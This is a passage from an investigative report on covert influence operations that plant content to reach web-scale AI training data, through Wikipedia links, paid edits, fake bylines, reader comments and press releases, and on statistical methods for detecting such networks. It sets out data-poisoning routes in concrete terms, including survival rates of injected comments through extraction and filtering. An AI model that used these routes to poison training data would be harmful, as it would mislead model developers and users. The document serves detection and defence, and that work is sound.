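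A link is also not always an endorsement. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of other websites, 81% of the pages treated the Pravda article as credible. The proportions are very different in Community Notes, the corrections that users can attach to other people's posts on X. CheckFirst examined 153 notes that mentioned Pravda sites, and about 110 offered evidence against a claim. An investigator therefore has to read the passage around each link before counting it as support.

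Most websites that treated the network as credible probably did so in good faith. Their pages are organic, even where they repeat a planted claim. The operator still benefits, because readers and crawlers find the claim on a site with no technical connection to the network.

When a legitimate site cites a planted page, little of the original page remains except its address. The citing author usually summarises the claim in new words, so text comparison fails, and the server records point to the citing site. The link is easy to find if its domain is known, because a domain search works in any language. The search misses domains that nobody has identified yet and claims that have passed through another site, for example when a blog repeats a Pravda article and Wikipedia cites the blog. Extraction programs also often drop the addresses behind links, so a claim can reach a training set without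 the link that would have identified its source.

### Paid edits to Wikipedia

An operator can also change what a Wikipedia article says without linking to anything suspicious. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) reports that partners at Portland Communications, a London public-relations firm, ordered paid edits that benefited its clients. The practice breaches the British profession's code of conduct. The firm had already been caught doing it once, and former employees told the Bureau that it then started hiring middlemen. One recalled that the question was "how we could keep doing it without getting caught".

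According to these insiders, the subcontractors buried references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup. They also removed evidence that a billion-dollar Gates-funded project had failed, and promoted one side of Libya's post-Gaddafi government. Many changes were subtler, such as placing bad press below a description of a client's charitable work or replacing a critical reference with a more favourable one.

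These edits meet the definition of planted content because a paying client directed them and readers could not tell. Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose who pays them, and the same edits would not have been covert with that disclosure.

An edit that removes or moves criticism adds no new passage for an investigator to search for. A snapshot taken afterwards looks like any other version of the article, and a removed sentence is absent from the training data that the snapshot provides. To find the change, an investigator has to compare versions in the edit history. Such comparisons also turn up many legitimate edits, because editors remove criticism every day for good reasons, such as a poor source.

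Overlap between an account's edits and a firm's client list is more informative, especially if the clients have little else in common. Someone who has improved ten pages about Qatar may just be interested in Qatar. Favourable edits by one account about Qatar, a Gates-funded project and Libyan politics would be stranger. Suppose that, for each of three such pages, one in 200 active editors has changed it. If editors chose pages independently, about one in 8 million would have changed all three. The true share would be much higher, because very busy editors change thousands of pages, so the investigator should compare the account with others that are equally active.

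Middlemen can defeat this comparison by using a separate account for each client. They also put another business between the account and the firm, so even Wikipedia's private records of an account's network addresses might lead only to a subcontractor. The Bureau had former employees who could explain who had ordered the work, which the edit history probably could not have revealed.

### Articles under invented names

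Newspapers and opinion sites accept articles from outside writers, so an operator can publish on them under invented names. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed an Iranian operation that did this and named it Bogus Bylines. The operation used seven fictitious journalists, most of them supposedly American. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

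Accounts of OpenAI's findings differ on how many outlets published the articles. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) at more than a dozen, and InternetUA at no fewer than 20. The accounts may differ in whether they count outlets that reprinted an article from elsewhere.

The operators wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Persian. They had it compare an English draft with a particular outlet's submission guidelines, suggest revisions and write the covering email to the editor. Most of the articles were about international politics and the war involving Iran, Israel and the United States, and their number rose after the war began. Mina points out that their arguments were not necessarily false. Fact-checking alone would therefore not have exposed the operation.

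Some articles got in through people editors already trusted. The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, published a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" that came from PeaceVoice, a small think tank in Oregon that had sent the paper material for years. InternetUA reports that the publisher liked the column and saw no need to check the author because he knew PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known the author was fake either. At Daily Kos, an American political site, Hoskins used the community pages, where members can publish without prior review by staff. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles under the operation's names, roughly a fifth of the total.

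Publishing on legitimate sites hides most of the signatures of a covert network. The operation had no news sites of its own that investigators could link through servers or advertising codes. Its articles appeared in outlets with real audiences, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, so comparing output with readership would have shown nothing unusual. If several newspapers printed the same column, syndication would have been the obvious and correct explanation. Signs of AI editing would not have helped much, because so many ordinary writers use AI.

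In return, the operators had to maintain seven false identities, which left public traces. Hoskins had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. His biography called him an American freelance writer, but account information shown on the platforms pointed to activity in Iran. His author photograph was AI-generated, and OpenAI's public verification tool could confirm that it came from OpenAI's software. The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign.

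A byline also works as a search term. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, a news report on the operation, describes articles that the newspaper's reporters found under three of the names, in outlets including International Policy Digest, Eurasia Review and Common Dreams. The search is most useful for rare names. A search for "Ervin B. Hoskins" would probably return few articles by anyone else, but many real people are called Alice Johnson or Jenny Williams, two other names the operation used.

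OpenAI had evidence beyond these public traces. It could see the Persian instructions, the drafts and the emails to editors, and could connect the seven names through the accounts that had worked on them. It eventually banned the accounts. Even with this evidence, it could not identify the people responsible, and concluded only that the activity resembled that of a business running influence campaigns for hire.

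Public evidence alone could probably have exposed Hoskins as an invention, because the photograph and the account locations contradict his biography. An investigator might then have noticed that Middle East Monitor had published articles under at least three of the other names, including Harrison. But writers on the same war often submit to the same outlets, so this would have been weak evidence that the names belonged together. The operation also posted social media comments in Persian and English, often minutes apart, which might have linked some of its accounts. Still, an investigator probably could not have found all seven names this way, or shown that one group had prepared the articles.

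A false name is also weak evidence of planting. An Iranian dissident could have good reasons to write as an American, and someone else may invent a journalist just to collect the fee. In 2025, Business Insider and Wired removed articles by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. The articles were probably AI-generated, and it remained unclear who was behind them. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) reports doubts about whether four writers who had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in Forbes, HuffPost and elsewhere were real. If the sellers of those currencies secretly directed the articles, the articles were planted too, but for commercial reasons. Nobody seems to have measured how many freelance bylines are false.

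The method predates language models. OpenAI compared the seven journalists to "Alice Donovan", an invented writer from a Russian campaign in 2017. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that campaigns seemed to reach more people when they placed stories in established outlets than when they relied on fake social media accounts. On OpenAI's six-level scale of impact, the Iranian articles reached level four, while the same operation's comments reached only level two. None of this shows that the articles were meant for AI systems.

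Some of the articles stayed online after they were exposed. Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos have since deleted theirs, but any copies in earlier snapshots remain available to developers and investigators. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but the Port St. Joe Star published its column in September. The operators may have switched to another tool or had the text ready before the ban.

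### Reader comments

Posting a comment under someone else's article requires no editor and often no account. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach training text. They looked for comments on 181,857 archived pages, replaced existing comments with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of an open training pipeline.

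The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had them passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of all pages. The table follows 10,000 pages through the process.

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Archived pages | 10,000 |
| Pages with comments | 340 |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 244 |
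| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 70 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 13 |

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training corpus. An attacker could achieve at most 0.13%, because that would require posting a comment on every page that has comments, or about 71 million comments in a snapshot of 2.1 billion pages.

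The experiment was a simulation, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them. They set up private copies of WordPress, the most common software on pages with comments, and confirmed that automated programs could post to them and that the comments survived extraction. But these copies were set to allow anonymous comments. In a larger count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let visitors post without creating an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further, and a crawler would also have to return to the page after the comment appeared.

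Other pipelines could give higher or lower figures. The pipeline in the simulation keeps only English text, and that filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. Graf and colleagues warn that comments could have more influence in languages with less text online, where fewer comments make up a given share of the text.

A comment, like any short passage in a long page, is hard to find by comparing whole pages. Two otherwise unrelated 1,000-word pages that share a 37-word comment have a similarity of less than 0.02, and the simulation's deduplication step did not change how many comments survived. An exact phrase search would find every copy that the operator had not reworded.

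The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often. The article probably affects filtering more than a short comment underneath it does.

Comments come with a date and a name, and site owners can usually see the network address of whoever posted them. But each owner sees only their own site's records. A company that filters spam for many sites would be better placed to notice that the same address had posted on thousands of them.

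Graf and colleagues propose several checks for developers. An extraction program could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare snapshots of the same page and treat comments that appeared between crawls as riskier. Removing comments would be the most reliable of these, but it would discard useful discussions. Comparing snapshots would flag many harmless comments, since active pages gain new ones all the time, and it works only if the crawler captured the page more than once.

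Site owners could require accounts, limit how often a visitor can post, or use moderation software that detects repeated comments. Of the pages with comments, 85% use WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

Advertisements also put text on other people's pages, but the same researchers found that this text does not reach training data, because Common Crawl saves only the empty advertising slots. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray program code, not from advertisers.

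### Press releases

Distribution services place press releases on many sites for a fee, so a release can spread without a false author or a careless moderator. DFRLab found evidence that one such release had reached a model's training data. It came from the English-language channel of China Global Television Network (CGTN), a Chinese state broadcaster, and promoted a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. CGTN timed it to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. When given the release's opening, Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the rest almost word for word, including the documentary's title, *The Legacy of War*.

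Firms in the Glassbridge network also distribute press releases on their websites. Unlike the script-loaded articles on these sites, the releases are in the page itself and appear in Common Crawl. DFRLab also got the model to reproduce the phone numbers and web addresses of Glassbridge-linked firms from their announcements. An operator whose own articles never reach a training set may therefore get content into one through a paid release, perhaps without planning to.

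The CGTN release was organic in the sense used here because it named the broadcaster that issued it. The case shows that a release can get from a distribution service into a model, and a planted release presumably could too. It does not show that the release changed the model's answers about Iraq or the United States, and it is unclear which copy Meta used.

Press releases usually appear as identical text on many sites, so near-duplicates lose most of their value as evidence. Someone could plant a claim by issuing a release in the name of a front organisation, and the copying would look normal.

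The issuer's name and contact details then become the most useful public traces. If supposedly independent organisations give the same uncommon phone number in their releases, the number can connect them, much as a shared analytics code can. As with a shared code, the connection may be innocent, because several clients may use the same public-relations firm. The distribution service knows who paid, but outsiders normally can't see its customer records.

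### Signatures lost, kept and gained

In the table, "lost" means that a signature no longer points to the operator, even if an investigator can still measure it. The entries for Wikipedia links and Bogus Bylines are based on real cases, and those for comments are based on the simulation. Several of the others follow from how each route works.

| Route | Lost | Kept | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to planted pages | Hosting and registration, output against readership, usually the wording | The claim, and any burst in the number of links | Link targets, and edit histories on Wikipedia |
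| Paid Wikipedia edits | Hosting and registration, output against readership, and the text itself if the edit only removes material | Timing of the edits | Edit histories, overlap between an account's edits and a firm's clients |
| Articles under invented names | Hosting and registration, output against readership | Copied wording, though syndication may explain it | Reused bylines, author photographs, social media profiles, private account records at AI companies |
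| Reader comments | Hosting and registration, output against readership, similarity between whole pages | Repeated phrases and trigger strings, unless someone rewords them | Commenters' names and dates, site owners' private logs |
| Press releases | Hosting and registration, output against readership, most of the value of near-duplicates | Wording and release date | Issuers' names and contact details, distributors' private customer records |

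## How much several signatures prove together

An investigator often has several weak signatures for the same sites. If the signatures are independent, the investigator can multiply the odds that the sites are planted by each signature's likelihood ratio. But many signatures have a common cause, and multiplying their ratios then counts the same evidence more than once.

### An illustrative calculation

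Suppose one in every 1,000 groups of similar-looking websites is planted. The percentages below are invented, although the 19% for copied text is close to the share of news articles that have a near-copy at another outlet.

| Signature | Planted groups | Organic groups | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | 89% | 19% | 4.7 |
| Shared rare code | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Low readership | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |

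For a group with all three signatures, the ratios multiply to about 85. The odds rise from 1:999 to 85:999, a probability of about 8%.

Counting the groups shows why this is too high. Of 100,000 groups, 100 are planted, and about 40 of those have all three signatures. Among the 99,900 organic groups, 4,995 share a code, and about 2,500 of these also have few readers. Multiplying the ratios assumes that 19% of these 2,500 groups, or 475, have copied text. But most organic sites that share a code have the same owner, and newspapers with the same owner reprint each other's articles. If 81% of the 2,500 groups have copied text, about 2,025 organic groups have all three signatures. The probability that a group with all three is planted is then 40 in 2,065, or about 2%.

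Once the investigator knows about the shared code, the ratio for copied text is

P(copied text | planted, shared code) / P(copied text | organic, shared code) = 0.89 / 0.81 ≈ 1.1.

The two signatures together contribute a factor of 11, not 47, whichever one the investigator finds first. If the copied text comes first, it contributes a factor of 4.7, and the shared code then contributes a further factor of only 2.3. The 81% is invented, but Metales and colleagues found that common ownership is a frequent reason for copying, so the two signatures are not independent.

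If the base rate is higher, and one in ten groups under investigation is planted, the three signatures raise the probability to 69%, even after the correction for dependence. However, the investigator can't count evidence already used to select the groups. If a search for shared codes produced the list, every group on it has a shared code, so only the copied text and low readership are new evidence. Those two signatures raise the probability from 10% to about 18%.

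### Signatures with a common cause

Many pairs of signatures occur together on honest sites for an ordinary reason.

| Signatures | Possible common cause |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text and shared code | One publisher owns several papers |
| Shared server and registration date | A web designer set up several clients' sites together |
| Near-duplicate text and a burst across many sites | An agency released a popular story |
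| Near-duplicate text and very high output | A program copies articles automatically |
| Trigger-like string and shared code | The sites use the same template |

Other pairs should be nearly independent. The choice of an analytics account has little to do with whether articles appear just before a crawl, and a trigger string in an article's text, outside any template, should have little to do with where the site is hosted. These are inferences from how the signatures arise, and nobody seems to have measured the dependence on real websites.

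Some signatures are stronger evidence together than the product of their likelihood ratios would indicate. Newspapers in an honest chain often share an advertising account, and unrelated papers naturally name different owners, but an honest publisher has less reason to use one account for several papers while presenting them as independent. Content farms also do this, so the combination is better evidence of concealment than of planting.

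DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) applies several signatures to pro-Russian news sites before Armenia's June 2026 election. Five sites shared an AdSense account. Nine had counters from Yandex Metrica, a Russian analytics service, with ID numbers within a range of 182. Yandex numbers its counters in order of registration, so someone probably set these up together. One web studio built eighteen of the sites, and at least six sites published the same video under the same headline within three minutes.

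These four findings are not independent evidence. A studio that registered counters for several clients in one sitting would get neighbouring numbers, so the counters add little once the studio is known. The AdSense account is stronger evidence of common control, but only four of the nine sites with neighbouring counters use it, so common control of the other five is less certain. DFRLab disregarded a Cloudflare address that two sites shared, and treated seven identical files on those sites only as a lead.

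It also checked mainstream Armenian outlets and found almost no shared advertising codes and no dominant web developer. The comparison is useful but probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers added sites to the pro-Russian group by following shared identifiers, so those sites were bound to have identifiers in common. The mainstream outlets were among the country's most popular and may be better able to afford their own developers. Small commercial news sites would have been a fairer comparison.

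### Thresholds and models of chance

An investigator also has to decide how much similarity is suspicious. Researchers who look for coordinated social media accounts have the same problem, but more data. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work, covering 125 papers in its current version. Most methods build a similarity network by linking accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same web address, then remove weak links and look for tightly connected groups. An investigator could do the same with websites, linking those that share text, codes or servers.

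Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers typically choose the threshold for a weak link arbitrarily. The time within which two actions count as simultaneous ranges from one second to more than a week. The field also has no agreed null model of how much similarity to expect by chance.

A fixed similarity threshold can be badly misleading. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compared accounts by the hashtags they used. Two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that much overlap less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Busy accounts use many of the same popular hashtags, just as large news aggregators carry many of the same stories.

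Silva and colleagues then combined three kinds of behaviour by multiplying their p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The product is not itself a p-value, even for independent tests. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but two independent tests give a product that small by chance about 17% of the time. The usual corrections for this assume independence, and the researchers note that their indicators are not independent. They therefore used the product only to rank accounts.

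The best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75 on nine known operations, where guessing would give 0.5. Its AUC was close to 1 for a Venezuelan operation but only 0.34 for an Iranian one.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested four null models on seven kinds of behaviour in 26 known operations. Under the model that allows for many people reacting to a popular post at the same time, 36% of the combinations of operation and behaviour had a signal strong enough for easy detection. Under the model that allows least for ordinary habits, 84% did. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what the researcher considers normal.

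They also found that a tightly connected group is poor evidence of coordination. Under one of the null models, the signal in 51 cases was too weak for any method to detect the operation reliably. A standard search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of those cases. Only 15 of the 51 cases produced a group with more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would be likely to contain.

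Iannucci and colleagues gained less from pooling seven behaviours than they would have if the behaviours had been independent and equally informative. In that case, pooling M behaviours lets researchers detect a signal that is weaker by a factor of √M, or about 2.6 for seven behaviours. But two accounts had, on average, only 1.34 of the seven behaviours in common, and different parts of an operation took part in different behaviours. Pooling made no operation easy to detect that wasn't already easy to detect from a single behaviour. It also produced many false positives. Typically, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group that their main method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the null model.

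Comparison with ordinary accounts can overturn a finding. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported strategic interaction among the operations of thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. None of its 197 tests showed a statistically significant link between two states.

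The comparison group should include people who coordinate for honest reasons. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) uses politicians and academics, since academics often post about the same conference or promote the same paper. For websites, the equivalent would be newspaper chains and commercial content farms.

For websites, researchers have measured the error rates of copy detection and of classifiers based on infrastructure, but apparently not of a combination of signatures such as copied text, a shared code and low readership. An investigator could measure this rate by running the whole procedure on groups of sites with a declared owner. If none of 300 such groups passes the threshold, the false positive rate could still be 1%, so the test would not justify a likelihood ratio above 100.

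Verified examples of planted content are harder to find than examples of genuine content. Most of the labelled data on coordinated accounts comes from operations that Twitter identified, and there is no comparable collection for planted websites.

### The Social Design Agency files

Leaked files, private account records and former employees can reveal who ordered the content, which a site's signatures rarely do. OpenAI's account records, for example, exposed Operation Bogus Bylines. Such evidence is also less likely to have the same innocent cause as the signatures.

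In June 2026, Bloomberg described 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin and is under American, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that most of the files have no company logo, but European officials and researchers consider them genuine. The journalists also checked part of the material. Screenshots in the files showed 42 websites in the operation's publishing system, and old domain records confirmed that all 42 had existed, almost all at one Russian server address that also appears in the files.

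Two of the plans were for reference sites copied from Wikipedia. *Projects 2026*, translated on Khodorkovsky's blog, is a planning file in which the agency describes its own progress. The table separates the plans from what the agency reported and what Bloomberg found.

| Country | Planned | Reported by the agency | Found by Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | A Wikipedia clone with 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Servers running, over 50,000 pages in a database | Three wiki-style sites, suspended on 9 June |
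| Germany | 100 edited articles a month, used to "train" six AI platforms | Servers running, over 200,000 pages in a database | No reference site identified |

The Armenian proposal, dated 14 April, was to insert pro-Russian material into the most-read pages and accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. Hosting the site in Turkey would hide the Russian connection. Baker and Bengani found three sites, spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info, which shared a server address, dated from January 2026 and contained Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia. spyurk.cyou's page on the Armenian diaspora left out references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

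These signatures would have proved little without the leak. Anyone may copy Wikipedia, and a hobbyist who made three such sites would probably register them together and put them on one server. The altered page is more suspicious, but an investigator would have had to compare it with the original to notice the change. The link to the agency depends on how well the sites fit its plans. The company hosting spyurk.cyou had an office in Turkey. Websites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure describes as working with the agency, credited images to spyurk.cyou, although the same images were available elsewhere. The agency very probably ran the three sites, but this is an inference, because the journalists do not report that the files name any of them.

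Accounts differ on whether the 200,000 German pages had been created. Baker and Bengani write that they "were created", and United24 Media also reports this in *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*. But osna.fm reports in *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* that the project is "set to encompass" that many. The translated file supports only the narrower claim that the pages were in a database while the agency was still assembling the content. It includes no statement that any were online.

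Most of the pages would not have contained new propaganda either. If the database holds copied Wikipedia articles, as the plan for a clone suggests, editing 100 a month would change only 1,200 in the first year, or 0.6% of the total. Media.am describes the 50,000 Armenian pages as "edited", but the translated file mentions only pages in a database. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* refers to "thousands of fake websites", far more than the 42 that Bloomberg confirmed.

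Several of these reports repeat Bloomberg, and others draw on a cache of files that Delfi Estonia obtained and, according to VSquare, shared with its partners, so they don't independently confirm one another. Bloomberg's check of domain records adds more evidence than another article about the same files would.

The files are unusually good evidence of intent because the agency listed AI platforms among its targets. The translated file doesn't explain how the agency would "train" them. An outsider cannot train a commercial model directly, so the agency may have meant feeding the articles to chatbots, or just publishing them where chatbots would find them.

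A leak can also test earlier conclusions. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, describes leaked internal progress reports on two false stories about property supposedly bought by the leaders of Armenia and Ukraine. The researchers had already attributed both stories to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. The progress reports confirm that someone was running the stories as campaigns and that a Kremlin official discussed them.

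### Why known cases mislead

Investigators can overestimate how strongly a signature points to planting if they know only the networks they have caught. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 planted networks, half of them with careless operators. Sites share a rare code in 45 of the 50 careless networks but only 5 of the 50 careful ones, so the true rate is 50%. If investigators find networks by searching for shared codes, every network they know of will have one, and the rate will appear to be 100%. If 5% of organic groups also share a code, the likelihood ratio will seem to be 20 when it is really 10.

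The error is worse when the shared code is missing. Half the planted networks have no shared code, compared with 95% of organic groups, so its absence favours the organic explanation by less than two to one. Someone judging by the known cases would wrongly conclude that a group without a shared code could not be planted.

Iannucci and colleagues found a sign of this bias in data on social media accounts. Their simplest null models, which don't account for people's daily habits, recovered the known operations best. The operators had apparently made little effort to imitate ordinary timing. The researchers suggest that Twitter may have missed accounts that hid better, although the way the ordinary accounts were sampled could also explain the result.

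One remedy is to record how investigators first discovered each network, and to measure a signature only in networks they found without using it. The 42 websites in the leaked screenshots are useful for this because Bloomberg did not find them by searching for a common server, yet almost all of them shared one. But a single agency ran them from one publishing system, so they are closer to one observation than to 42. Leaks also have a selection bias, since they expose organisations with poor security or unhappy staff.

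### What a finding can claim

The wording of a finding should depend on the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | What an investigator can report |
|---|---|
| Copied text, a common host or low readership alone | The sites have this feature in common |
| Several signatures that one owner or supplier could explain | The sites may be connected and deserve a closer look |
| A rare account code in active use on every site, with copying and intermediaries ruled out | The sites very likely have a common operator |
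| The same code, and false statements that the sites are independent | The operator is hiding its control |
| Records or witnesses showing that someone secretly ordered the content to spread a claim | The content is planted |
| The operator's own plans or statements about AI systems | The operator intended to reach AI systems |

The signatures of the three Armenian wiki sites alone would have justified only the second statement. With the leak, an investigator can say that the sites were very probably planted and that the agency behind them wanted to influence AI systems. Nobody has shown that any model learned from them.

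Finding no signatures is good evidence that content is organic only if the search would probably have found signatures in planted content. A search for copied text will miss an operator who rewords every article, and server records will not expose one who publishes in real newspapers.

Small operations are also harder to detect. In the model of Iannucci and colleagues, every pair of accounts gets a score that averages zero if only chance is at work. No test can reliably detect a small group of k accounts among n unless the group's average score is above roughly

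√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

Among 10,000 accounts, detecting a group of 20 requires a signal strength of about 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for a group of 200. The numbers would differ for websites, but a network of five careful sites would probably be much harder to find than one of 200. An investigator who finds nothing should therefore report which texts, records and dates the search covered, and how small a network it could have detected.
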